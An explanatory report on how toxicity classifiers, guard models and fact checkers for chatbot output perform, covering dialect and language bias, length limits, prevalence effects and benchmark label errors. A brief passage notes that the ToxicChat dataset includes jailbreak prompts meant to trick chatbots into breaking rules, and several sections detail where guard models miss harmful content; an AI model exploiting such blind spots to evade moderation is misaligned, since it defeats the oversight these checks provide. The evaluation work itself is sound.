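Some false alarms come from the people who labelled the training data. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined the two tweet collections on which Röttger and colleagues later trained their encoders. In both, tweets in African-American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive". A classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly called 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in this dialect offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English associated with white speakers. A classifier trained on the larger collection wrongly called tweets abusive at rates of 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively.

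Perspective had the same problem with African-American English. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in that dialect, a score of 95%. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found systematic racial bias in all of them.

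Sap and colleagues then tested whether more information would change the labels. They showed crowd workers 1,351 tweets and asked whether each could offend anyone. Without further information, the workers said yes for 42.5% of the tweets in African-American English. The share fell to 33.1% when the researchers told them the dialect, and to 30.1% when they encouraged them to consider the author's likely race. A classifier trained on the first set of labels would therefore find more toxicity in the same tweets than one trained on the others. When a company compares toxicity between groups of users, the differences it finds may reflect their dialects.

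#### Stories and pasted text

People also give chatbots novels to summarise and ask them to write villains. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) searched users' messages for abuse with a word list and a rule to limit false matches in long messages. Without the rule, the share of messages flagged for profanity rose from 0.79% to 1.03%. In four categories, including insults and threats, the rule removed 21% to 25% of the flags. The removed flags came from material such as pasted books, fiction and code. An encoder is less crude than a word list, but if it scores a passage on its own, it has no information about whether the user pasted it from a novel.

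### Hidden insults, other languages and long texts

Harmful text can get a low score because it contains none of the expected words. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses hate that depends on background knowledge. They also describe a 2025 study in which Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human labels for incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. A classifier with that F1 and equal precision and sensitivity would miss two thirds of the uncivil tweets, and two thirds of the tweets it flagged would be civil. The poor match is partly because political incivility differs from toxicity. For example, a politician can accuse an opponent of treason in polite language.

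#### Languages

A classifier can underrate insults even in a language it supports. Hartmann and colleagues, citing *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021), report that Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) mentions another word that Perspective underrated, "presstitute", an Indian insult for journalists that combines "press" and "prostitute".

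German text shows the opposite error: its toxicity scores are too high. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) scored 3.9 million tweets from 16 countries. The median score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and 0.023 elsewhere. To test whether the German tweets were actually more toxic, the researchers translated 10,000 of them, all about Covid vaccines, into English and scored both versions. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher, while Italian tweets and their English translations scored almost the same. When Italian tweets were translated into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher, so the gap was not just due to insults being lost in translation. Summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher in German, with a median of 0.03 against 0.01 in English.

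These seemingly small differences matter once a threshold is applied. At 0.7, the value that Perspective recommends, about ten times as many German tweets as English translations would count as toxic. A chatbot company's reported toxicity could therefore rise just because it gained customers in Germany.

#### Length

Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. Hartmann and colleagues credit Talas and Hutchings (2023) with this finding. The limit is long enough for most comments, but it covers only about the first 80 words of an English answer. In a 300-word chatbot answer, almost three quarters of the text does not affect the score, and adding a polite opening pushes more of the substance past the limit.

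A team can split long answers into pieces and flag an answer if any piece exceeds the threshold, but longer answers are then more likely to be wrongly flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag almost 8% of harmless answers that consist of four pieces. A model that writes longer answers would therefore look more toxic.

### One day of Twitter

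The studies so far mostly isolate one type of error. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how well classifiers find hate speech in ordinary traffic. They took all tweets posted on September 21, 2022 and drew a random sample of 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three trained annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, only 0.7% were hateful.

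The researchers compared classifiers by average precision. They lowered the score threshold step by step and averaged the precision as the classifier found more of the hateful tweets. Average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck.

The drop is partly due to prevalence. Random ordering would give an average precision of about 0.7% on the tweets and about 69% on the English HateCheck sentences, 69% of which are hateful. The classifiers were therefore much better than chance on real tweets, but not good enough for the number of tweets they flagged to give a usable rate of hate speech. Even the best classifier for each language or country had no threshold at which both precision and sensitivity were above 50%.

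Offensive tweets that attacked no protected group were a major cause of false alarms. They were between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones, and they made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Many of the neutral tweets with high scores quoted or mentioned hate speech. The hateful tweets that classifiers missed were often about politics, a subject that academic datasets underrepresent given how common political hate was on Twitter.

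Across the 12 samples, detection was better where the academic datasets had focused on the same targets as the real hate speech (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. There were only 12 samples, and they contained between 31 (Kenya) and 430 (India) hateful tweets, so the results for individual places are uncertain. Still, there is little reason here to expect that a larger dataset would help if it focused on different targets from the real hate speech.

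Perspective's average precision beat that of the best open-source classifier in every language except German, by a wide margin in French (37.7% against 16.0%) but only slightly in English (10.1% against 9.0%). In Nigeria it scored far lower than the best open-source classifier (8.6% against 30.9%), perhaps because that classifier was trained on labels with a similar definition of hate. Earlier comparisons on academic datasets had put academic classifiers ahead. Tonneau and colleagues think that Perspective did better on real tweets because Jigsaw had optimised it for unfamiliar text. Critics have documented Perspective's errors unusually well, but a researcher who switched to an academic classifier because of them would often have got worse results.

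### Disagreement about what is toxic

Some of what looks like classifier error is disagreement between people. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, people who identified as LGBTQ+ and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Research by Perspective API's own team, listed on its website, also found that labellers' identities significantly affected their labels.

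No classifier can agree with everyone about what is toxic, because people disagree with each other. In the study by Sap and colleagues, pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone. If a classifier disagrees with one person's labels about as often as another person would, more training may not reduce the disagreement. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that a successor to Perspective should report how much people agree about a text, so that users can see which cases are contested.

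Disagreement about toxicity does not explain the worst errors. HateCheck contains only sentences with labels that nearly all annotators accepted, yet Perspective wrongly flagged 96% of those that negated a hateful statement. Disagreement also does not explain why a German tweet would score higher than its English translation.

### From comments to chatbots

Before guard models were common, researchers used Perspective to measure whether language models had become less toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested this practice in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, using a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They removed documents with high Perspective scores from its training data, discarded outputs that a second classifier labeled toxic, and steered the model away from toxic wording as it generated text.

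In their benchmark, the model generated 25 short continuations of each prompt, and they counted how often at least one had a toxicity score above 0.5. For harmless prompts, this happened 44% of the time with the original model and 1% of the time with the strictest filtering of both training data and outputs.

The researchers then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model version. The average human rating fell as the average Perspective score fell, so the metric put the versions in roughly the right order. But high scores for individual continuations became much less reliable after strong detoxification, when most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 were false alarms.

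This is expected when toxic text becomes rare. Detoxification removes toxic text faster than it removes harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags, so errors make up a growing share of the flagged text. In the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A team that kept trying to lower the score would increasingly be training its model to avoid writing about gay people.

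This can distort comparisons between dialects. For the filtered model, Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% of prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect and found about 2% and 4% toxic, a difference well within the margin of error. The benchmark also cut off continuations after a fixed number of word pieces, which could create a swearword by cutting short a word such as "assistant".

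#### What users type

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, tested classifiers on users' prompts rather than chatbots' replies. They collected 10,166 prompts that people had sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, and labelled 7.1% of them as toxic. The toxic prompts included "jailbreaks", which try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

| Classifier | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
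| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3% | 11.7% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw's comments | 57.1% | 19.0% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% |

Perspective raised only about three flags for every 100 toxic prompts, so a metric that counted its flags would have missed nearly all the toxicity. On Twitter, its main problem had been too many flags. The misses are partly due to a difference in how toxicity is defined, because Perspective was built to find rude comments and a polite request for a racist story contains no insult.

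The last two rows are the most useful for a team with its own data. The same small encoder found more than three times as many toxic prompts after training on chatbot prompts instead of comments. Combining six older datasets did not close the gap, giving a sensitivity of 37.2% even though some of those datasets were much larger.

The labels may also leave out some toxic prompts, because the researchers saved work by treating prompts with a very low Perspective score as harmless without reading them. In a trial, this would have missed one of 48 toxic prompts. All the systems in the table are now old, and OpenAI has since replaced its moderation model, so the figures are most useful as a measure of how far chat differs from comments.

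### Guard models on unfamiliar conversations

Guard models are trained on conversations with AI systems, which removes part of this mismatch. *TRACE* (2026) lists the training data for several of them. Google trained ShieldGemma on 10,500 examples, and Meta trained the first version of Llama Guard on 13,997. Both sets came partly from the same public collection of assistant conversations. YuFeng-XGuard, from 2026, was trained on 2.8 million examples.

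In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 guard models, moderation services and general language models, none of them their own. On clear cases, the best specialised systems detected 93% to 96% of harmful prompts and answers, about the same as the best general models. Specialised systems typically ran about five times faster.

Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline cases and wrote or generated much of the text themselves. Each of their two test sets had only 300 harmless examples, so a system that passed all 300 could still wrongly flag up to about 1% of similar text. If 0.5% of answers were toxic, that error rate would produce about twice as many false flags as there are toxic answers. The test can help a team choose a filter, but it cannot show that the filter's specificity is high enough to measure rare events.

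The guards differ more clearly on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared several guards on datasets held out from training. WildGuard, NemoGuard and Qwen3Guard reached F1 scores between 82.8% and 84.8%, and the study's own model, LLaDA-Guard, reached 84.9%. Llama Guard 3 and 4 did worse on these mixed datasets but correctly passed 94.8% and 93.2% of prompts that only looked harmful. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard raised more false alarms on such prompts, and their probabilities were less reliable. A team that chose a guard by F1 could therefore report a higher rate of harmful prompts for a product whose users ask many innocent questions about poisons or weapons.

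Results can be much worse on specialised conversations. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three systems on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions between people and compared the systems' flags with human labels for harmful or inappropriate therapist responses.

| System | Share flagged as unsafe | Sensitivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
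| OpenAI's moderation service | 2% | 9% | 53% |
| ShieldGemma | 1% | 3% | 51% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28% | 34% | 51% |

All three balanced accuracies are barely above 50%, the score of a program that never flags anything. Llama Guard raised far more flags than the others, but it flagged harmful responses only about two percentage points more often than harmless ones. A Mistral model that the researchers had fine-tuned on mental-health answers did better but still poorly, with a sensitivity of 51% and a balanced accuracy of 58%. The study is small, and the therapists were human rather than chatbots. Even so, a company with a counselling chatbot could report a toxicity rate of 1% or 28% for the same conversations, depending on the classifier, and would learn little from either rate about how many responses were harmful.

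### What a written policy fixes

An encoder learns an implicit definition of toxicity from thousands of labelled examples. A guard model can take a written policy along with the text, and users can at least read that policy. If the guard follows it, a company can exempt quotations and fiction, or allow mild swearing, by editing the policy instead of labelling a new training set. The guard can also take the user's question along with the chatbot's answer, which helps it distinguish a racist remark from an explanation of one.

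A guard model can accept a new policy as input and still largely apply the categories from its training. Hartmann and colleagues describe Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as models that take their definition from the prompt, but *TRACE* marks both as not supporting user-defined categories. Kim and colleagues tried to make their three systems comparable by giving one system's categories and rules to another, but got no reliable results. OpenAI's service, for instance, kept to its fixed set of categories.

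*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a guard for the games platform Roblox and reports that guards that did well on familiar datasets failed to generalise to a more detailed set of rules based on the platform's needs. Roblox's own guard did better on those rules and scored 79.1% on ToxicChat, which was not in its training data. The company designed both the guard and the test of those rules, so the results are better evidence that detailed rules are hard for guards to apply than that Roblox's guard applies them well.

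A guard can also follow its policy correctly and still give a misleading rate. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags in the counselling transcripts came from the "Specialized Advice" category, which treats specialised medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe. Giving advice is a normal part of counselling. Without the flags based only on this category, Llama Guard's rate could have been as low as about 3%, close to the other two. A team that reads only the total would mistake these flags for evidence of harm.

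The policy must also specify what the guard should judge. *CourtGuard* (2026) discusses a benchmark with separate labels for whether the prompt is harmful, the answer is harmful and the chatbot refused. If a user asks for bomb-making instructions and the chatbot declines, the prompt is harmful and the answer is not. A guard that returns one verdict for the whole exchange will disagree with one of these labels even if it interprets both messages correctly. If a metric of chatbot quality counted such exchanges as unsafe, it would penalise the chatbot for its users' requests.

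Whoever writes the prompt now decides what counts as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues warn that developers track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. Editing one sentence of the policy can change the reported toxicity rate, and unless the team stores the exact wording with each result, nobody can later tell whether the edit or a change in the chatbot caused the difference.

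## Checking claims against a source: how small fact checkers work and where they fail

A small fact checker takes a claim and a document and judges whether the document supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. If a chatbot summarises a company's press release and correctly adds that the company is based in Oslo, a fact not in the release, the addition is true but unsupported. If the release exaggerates the company's profits and the chatbot repeats the figure, the claim is supported but false. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the web page of the widely used benchmark LLM-AggreFact, calls support by a given document "grounded factuality" and does not cover whether models answer correctly from memory.

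*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) counted claims that a summary added to its source as errors even when they were true, partly because the summarising programs of the time were mostly wrong when they added something. That reason is probably weaker for today's models, which know more, so more of the flagged claims may be harmless.

Companies use these checkers mainly on summaries and on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and a language model answers from them. The usual metric is the share of claims or answers that the checker flags as unsupported. Sensitivity here therefore means the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags, and specificity means the share of supported claims that it does not flag. Many fact-checking papers use these terms the other way round.

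### From a document and an answer to a score

Most small checkers are built on an entailment model, whose score is the probability that one text follows from another. Developers trained the early models mostly on pairs of single sentences, and Laban and colleagues found that these models did badly on whole documents. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document supported a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence.

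SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and scores every pair. For each summary sentence, it keeps the highest score, which belongs to the document sentence that supports it best. These are the scores for the same example:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
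| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The third sentence now stands out. The simpler of SummaC's two versions then averages the highest scores, which gives 0.67 for the whole summary. With one entailment model, comparing pairs of sentences instead of whole texts raised average balanced accuracy on six collections of summaries from 56.4% to 70.3%.

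The average again partly hides the error, since a team that accepted every summary scoring above 0.5 would accept this one. The team could instead accept an answer only if every sentence passes, but then the checker would wrongly reject more long answers, just as a toxicity classifier wrongly flags more of them when it scores them in pieces.

AlignScore, from 2023, uses larger pieces. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it splits the document into passages of about 350 tokens (words and pieces of words) and the answer into sentences. It then takes each sentence's highest score across the passages and averages these scores. Its encoder, a RoBERTa model, was trained on seven kinds of task, including paraphrase and question answering as well as entailment.

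The company Vectara uses such a score for a public leaderboard of language models. Each model summarises the same private set of articles, and a classifier called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination and publishes each model's hallucination rate. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* presents the classifier as faster than having a large model grade the summaries, and as a way to avoid an "echo chamber" of similar models judging each other.

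### When the evidence is in two places

Taking the highest score works only if a single passage contains all the evidence. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer, "You can return the tablet within 60 days." One passage of the shop's terms allows 60 days for returning "Class B goods". Another, ten pages later, lists tablets as Class B goods. The claim is supported only when the two passages are read together. An entailment model might give the first passage a score of 0.30, the second 0.05 and the others almost nothing. The highest score is 0.30, so the checker labels the claim unsupported.

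Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would not solve the problem, because the claim "You can return the fridge within 60 days" may be false and would score about the same against the first passage.

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, measured this effect by running Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a checker that can read long documents whole, on full documents and on the same documents cut into passages of about 500 tokens. When documents of more than 500 words were cut, the checker judged claims to be supported about 6% less often. The change was largest for claims whose wording matched different parts of the document. In 8 of 11 datasets, cutting the document changed more than 10% of the verdicts on these claims from supported to unsupported, and less than 5% in the other direction. A chatbot that combines information from several pages can therefore get a worse score than one that copies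 single sentences.

#### Cutting off the document

Some teams give the checker only the beginning of the document instead of splitting it. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) show in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* that this can work very badly. They tested checkers that run on an ordinary laptop, using 2,000 items each for question answering, dialogue and summaries. They reported AUC, the chance that a checker rates a random unsupported text as more suspicious than a random supported one, where guessing gives 0.5.

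One entailment model, which received the first 800 characters of each source, reached an AUC of 0.795 on answers to questions and 0.713 on dialogue, but only 0.567 on summaries. The median summarized article was 3,458 characters long, so the model did not receive most of the text.

| Text given to the entailment model | AUC on summaries |
|---|---|
| First 400 characters | 0.507 |
| First 800 characters | 0.567 |
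| First 1,600 characters | 0.629 |
| First 3,200 characters | 0.577 |
| Passages of 800 characters, SummaC's method | 0.683 |

At 3,200 characters, the input usually exceeded the model's configured limit. Splitting worked best but needed about 20 times as many model runs.

#### Shared words

Faujdar and Kadvani got their best results, 0.873 on questions and 0.749 on dialogue, by combining entailment with a measure of similarity between the answer and its source. The combination treats similarity as a sign of error. This works on their test data, HaluEval, because ChatGPT wrote its false answers to sound plausible, and they resemble the source more than the correct answers do. On questions, even a simple count of shared word sequences did slightly better than the entailment model. On real traffic, the combination could penalise a chatbot for staying close to the source.

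Godbole and Jia found the opposite bias in five checkers they tested on human-labeled text. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most wording with the source. They also wrongly flagged more supported claims when the wording was very different from the source's. If a new version of a chatbot paraphrases more than the old one, its reported rate of unsupported claims may rise even though it is just as faithful to its sources.

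### Training data made for checking

How well a checker works depends partly on the entailment data used to train it. SummaC did worst with models trained only on SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, which have little in common with news. Even datasets with more varied text rarely require a model to combine information from several sentences.

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, had GPT-4 write training examples that require a fact checker to combine information from different sentences. They split a human-written claim into separate facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination. If the fact is that a bridge is older than a tunnel, one sentence could give the year the bridge opened and the other the year the tunnel opened. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all these sentences as a supported example. To make an unsupported example,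 it wrote the document again without one of the sentences.

The second document has the same subject and much of the same wording, but the claim no longer follows from it. Since the same claim appears with both kinds of document, a model cannot learn to judge the claim by its wording alone. A second method started from real documents. GPT-4 summarised a passage in one sentence, and the researchers removed the passage's sentences one at a time to see which facts still had support.

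MiniCheck is a language model with 770 million parameters, fine-tuned on 14,000 new examples and 21,000 from ANLI, a collection of difficult entailment examples. It averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy on ten datasets with human labels, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore, which was trained on 4.7 million examples. When the same model was trained on all of ANLI without the new examples, it averaged 61.4%. Checking about 13,000 claims cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

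The training examples are also limited to English, and the documents average fewer than 200 words, so the two sentences that support a fact are never far apart.

#### A checker with good results on new text

*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of synthetic data. Large models inserted errors into correct summaries, for example by changing "the company forecast growth" to "the company grew". The resulting checker learned to name the type of error, quote the evidence and propose a correction.

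The researchers report good transfer to six datasets not used in training. A version based on Qwen3-8B had an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims) of 83.7%, compared with 81.4% for MiniCheck and 85.9% for GPT-5. But a version based on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data, averaged 77.5%, lower than all four older checkers in the comparison. Good transfer evidently depends on the model being trained as well as on the quality of the synthetic data.

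### Errors in the test labels

Some apparent mistakes by checkers are mistakes in the labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 items from 14 datasets. Four large language models judged each item, and three further checks by language models filtered out disagreements with the label whose reasoning seemed unsound. The researchers reviewed the remaining 344 items themselves and concluded that 117 of the 1,749 labels (6.7%) were wrong and another 159 items (9.1%) were ambiguous. One ambiguous item depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

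Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items moved a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck from second to fifth place among nine systems. Its macro-F1 rose from 73.4% to 81.2%, but the score for OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7% to 85.4%.

The method may have favoured large language models, because it could find an error only where at least one of them disagreed with the label, and every correction moved the label towards a language model's answer. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models used in the search from the ranking, but other large models may make similar mistakes. The researchers also warn against applying their total of about 16% to the full datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the items first.

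The filtering removed about 42% of the original items, such as "This is not considered overpopulation," because a language model judged them unclear or impossible to verify on their own. Real answers contain many such sentences, and a checker that scores sentences one at a time must still score them.

Label errors do not explain all of MiniCheck's deficit. On the corrected items, it was much further behind o1 on two datasets that require several steps of reasoning. The table shows macro-F1 in percent, and o1 received nine worked examples in its prompt.

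| Source of the items | MiniCheck 7B | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact, claims about scientific findings | 89.8 | 93.2 |
| Eleven datasets from LLM-AggreFact | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| Hover, facts from several Wikipedia articles | 74.9 | 85.3 |
| CoverBench, complex material including tables | 59.3 | 75.1 |

Seo and colleagues reduced the gap by training a small model on chains of linked facts from Wikipedia. The model scored 81.0% on Hover and 66.0% on CoverBench, compared with 75.6% and 58.5% when trained only on ANLI.

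### The leaderboard in November 2026

LLM-AggreFact began as the ten datasets on which Tang and colleagues tested MiniCheck. It now has eleven datasets, with 29,320 test claims. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that decision models held the top five places by November 15, 2026. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent.

| System | Average of 11 datasets | AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | ExpertQA | REVEAL |
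|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max (Bespoke Labs) | 79.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 89.0 |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 79.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 | 89.6 |
| Decider v1.2 (Perplexity) | 78.7 | 65.5 | 60.6 | 90.3 |
| Jev 1.13.0 (TypeSafe) | 78.7 | 67.2 | 59.9 | 90.9 |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | 78.5 | 63.9 | 60.2 | 91.6 |

The average scores of the top five systems are within a point of each other, but each system scores about 30 points higher on REVEAL, which contains steps from chains of reasoning, than on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts. Performance therefore depends much more on which of these datasets a team's own data resembles than on which of the five systems it chooses.

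Hobbs and Hinson give detailed error rates for an unnamed commercial decision model. On REVEAL, it flags 80.8% of unsupported claims and 4.8% of supported ones. If the true share of unsupported claims doubled from 10% to 20%, the share it flags would rise from 12.4% to 20.0%. On ExpertQA, it flags 51.3% of unsupported claims and 29.9% of supported ones, so the same doubling would raise the share it flags only from 32.0% to 34.2%, a difference that a slight change in style could easily hide.

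ExpertQA scores have also barely improved. MiniCheck scored 59.0% on it in 2024 and GPT-4 scored 59.2%. The labels may be part of the problem. When Seo and colleagues reviewed 100 ExpertQA items, they judged 14 ambiguous and found support for at least 7 of the 50 labelled as unsupported.

#### Long articles

GauntletScore is a fact checker sold by a company of which Hobbs and Hinson are founders and shareholders. They have published its verdict on every test claim, so others can verify the score, but they keep the system closed. GauntletScore splits a claim into parts and queries two decision models about them. Unless both classify the claim as supported with high confidence, it also queries a large general model. Evidence against a claim counts only if two of the models agree.

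GauntletScore's average of 79.5% is level with the best system on the leaderboard. The largest difference is on AggreFact-CNN, where each "claim" is a whole summary of a news article, about three sentences long. GauntletScore scored 76.5% on it, and the next best system scored 70.1%. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and the unnamed decision model caught 21. Because there are so few unsupported summaries, the 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore's 76.5% is wide, from 69.8% to 83.0%.

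Much of the gain seems to come from checking the summary one sentence at a time, which makes a single wrong detail easier to find. This agrees with SummaC's results. Splitting each sentence into separate facts is less useful. When Tang and colleagues did this, the accuracy of eight checkers changed by −3.3 to +1.2 points, and the checks took two to four times as much computation.

#### The same accuracy, different rates

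Across all eleven datasets, GauntletScore catches 77.2% of unsupported claims, compared with 66.6% for the decision model, but it also wrongly flags more supported claims (18.1% against 10.9%). If 5% of a chatbot's claims were unsupported and these error rates held, GauntletScore would flag about 21% of all claims and the decision model about 14%. Without correction, GauntletScore would therefore overestimate the unsupported rate by more.

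Systems with almost equal balanced accuracy can differ in the same way, as Jev and a large general model did in Do Rosario and Atef's test on 495 claims. Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo and a small MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy on summaries of broadcast interviews, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the remaining error rate by 12.3 points and MiniCheck overestimated it by 11.2.

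The checkers were somewhat more reliable when comparing chatbots. Across eight datasets, GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of the comparisons between pairs of systems wrong, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B got 20% wrong. Each error was either missing a difference that the human labels showed or reporting one that they didn't. No checker ranked a system significantly above one that the human labels showed to be better.

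### Detectors that read a model's internal states

Another approach is to look for signs of error in the numbers that a language model computes while it writes. This can take little extra compute, since the model produces these numbers anyway, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models do not usually give.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested several of these detectors. ReDeEP, one of the best, had an AUC of up to 0.75 on Llama 2 7B's answers in RAGTruth, a dataset with three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and writing text from structured data. But 86% of the model's structured-data answers contained hallucinations, compared with about half on the other two tasks. A rule that looked only at the task, labelling every structured-data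 answer as hallucinated and no others, had an AUC of 0.71.

The researchers then tested detectors tuned on RAGTruth on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Overall AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55, practically no better than guessing. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise the type of task more than the errors. A company that used one could see its reported hallucination rate jump because more users asked for text based on tables.

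### The changes that matter most

The unnamed decision model was less accurate on long documents, with a balanced accuracy of 80.2% on those under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more. The two groups come from partly different datasets, so length may not be the only cause, but the experiments with splitting and cutting show that length itself matters.

When the source is a dialogue, a checker has to work out who said what and which points a speaker conceded. In an example interview from Tang and colleagues, one speaker says that airlines cannot control the weather or labour problems. Another replies, "Weather, I understand", and objects only to the claim about labour. A summary saying that experts disagree about both is wrong, even though it contains all the right words. The unnamed decision model caught only 47% of unsupported claims in summaries of broadcast interviews.

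**Tables and numbers.** Entailment models learn mostly from running text, and MiniCheck's weakest result was on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and structured data. It can also be unclear when a source supports a number. Rounding a source's 1,000.3 to 1,000 is fine in a news summary but may be wrong in a laboratory report. GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. In testing, this rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones.

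The ExpertQA scores suggest that specialist subjects are hard for small fact checkers, but MiniCheck did well on SciFact's scientific claims. The subject may matter less than whether the document states the evidence outright or assumes background knowledge. For example, if a medical source uses only a drug's abbreviation and the answer gives its full name, a checker may find no support for the answer.

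All eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact date from 2024 or earlier, so the benchmark tests even the newest checkers on text by older models. Bai and colleagues tested a related change by having a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write the errors. The balanced accuracy of their Qwen-based checker, averaged over error types, fell from 92.3% to 81.5%. Other models' scores also fell, so the new errors may simply have been harder to classify.

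Vectara's leaderboard shows how hard such changes are to interpret. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), written partly by Vectara staff, reports that language models still frequently add unsupported information when given the source. In the October 2026 figures that Hobbs and Hinson cite, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had 5.6%. Newer models may add more information that is not in the article. They may also paraphrase more or combine more distant passages, both of which other checkers wrongly flag. People would need to read a sample of the flagged summaries to distinguish these explanations, because the published rates fit either one.

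## Testing a classifier before use and watching for a shift afterwards

A high score in a developer's own test is weak evidence that a classifier will work on a team's text. Stricter tests are possible before release. After release, the team can compare new texts and scores with older ones with almost no effort, but these comparisons can show only that something has changed, not whether the classifier now makes more errors.

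### Why a random test set flatters a classifier

Developers usually shuffle a labelled collection, train on perhaps 80% of it and test on the rest. Both parts then share the same sources, topics and period, and often the same texts. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), which covers software that sorts purchase records into categories, found that after a random shuffle about 61% of the test records repeated text from the training records, because organisations buy the same things repeatedly. Keeping identical texts on the same side of the split reduced the figure to zero.

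Chatbot traffic is also repetitive. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) examined real prompts to OpenAI's models and noticed that heavy users often sent variations of one template. A random split would put some of these variations in the training set and others in the test set.

Removing repeats solves only part of the problem. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared random splits with new samples of similar text on seven language tasks in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, and the random splits gave overly optimistic results on all seven. In one task, a classifier built on BERT had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. On random splits, it avoided about 80% of the errors that guessing would produce, but only 45% on new samples. Random splits can also favour the wrong system. Removing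 one component from a program that labels parts of speech lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952, but raised its score on a new sample from 0.927 to 0.930.

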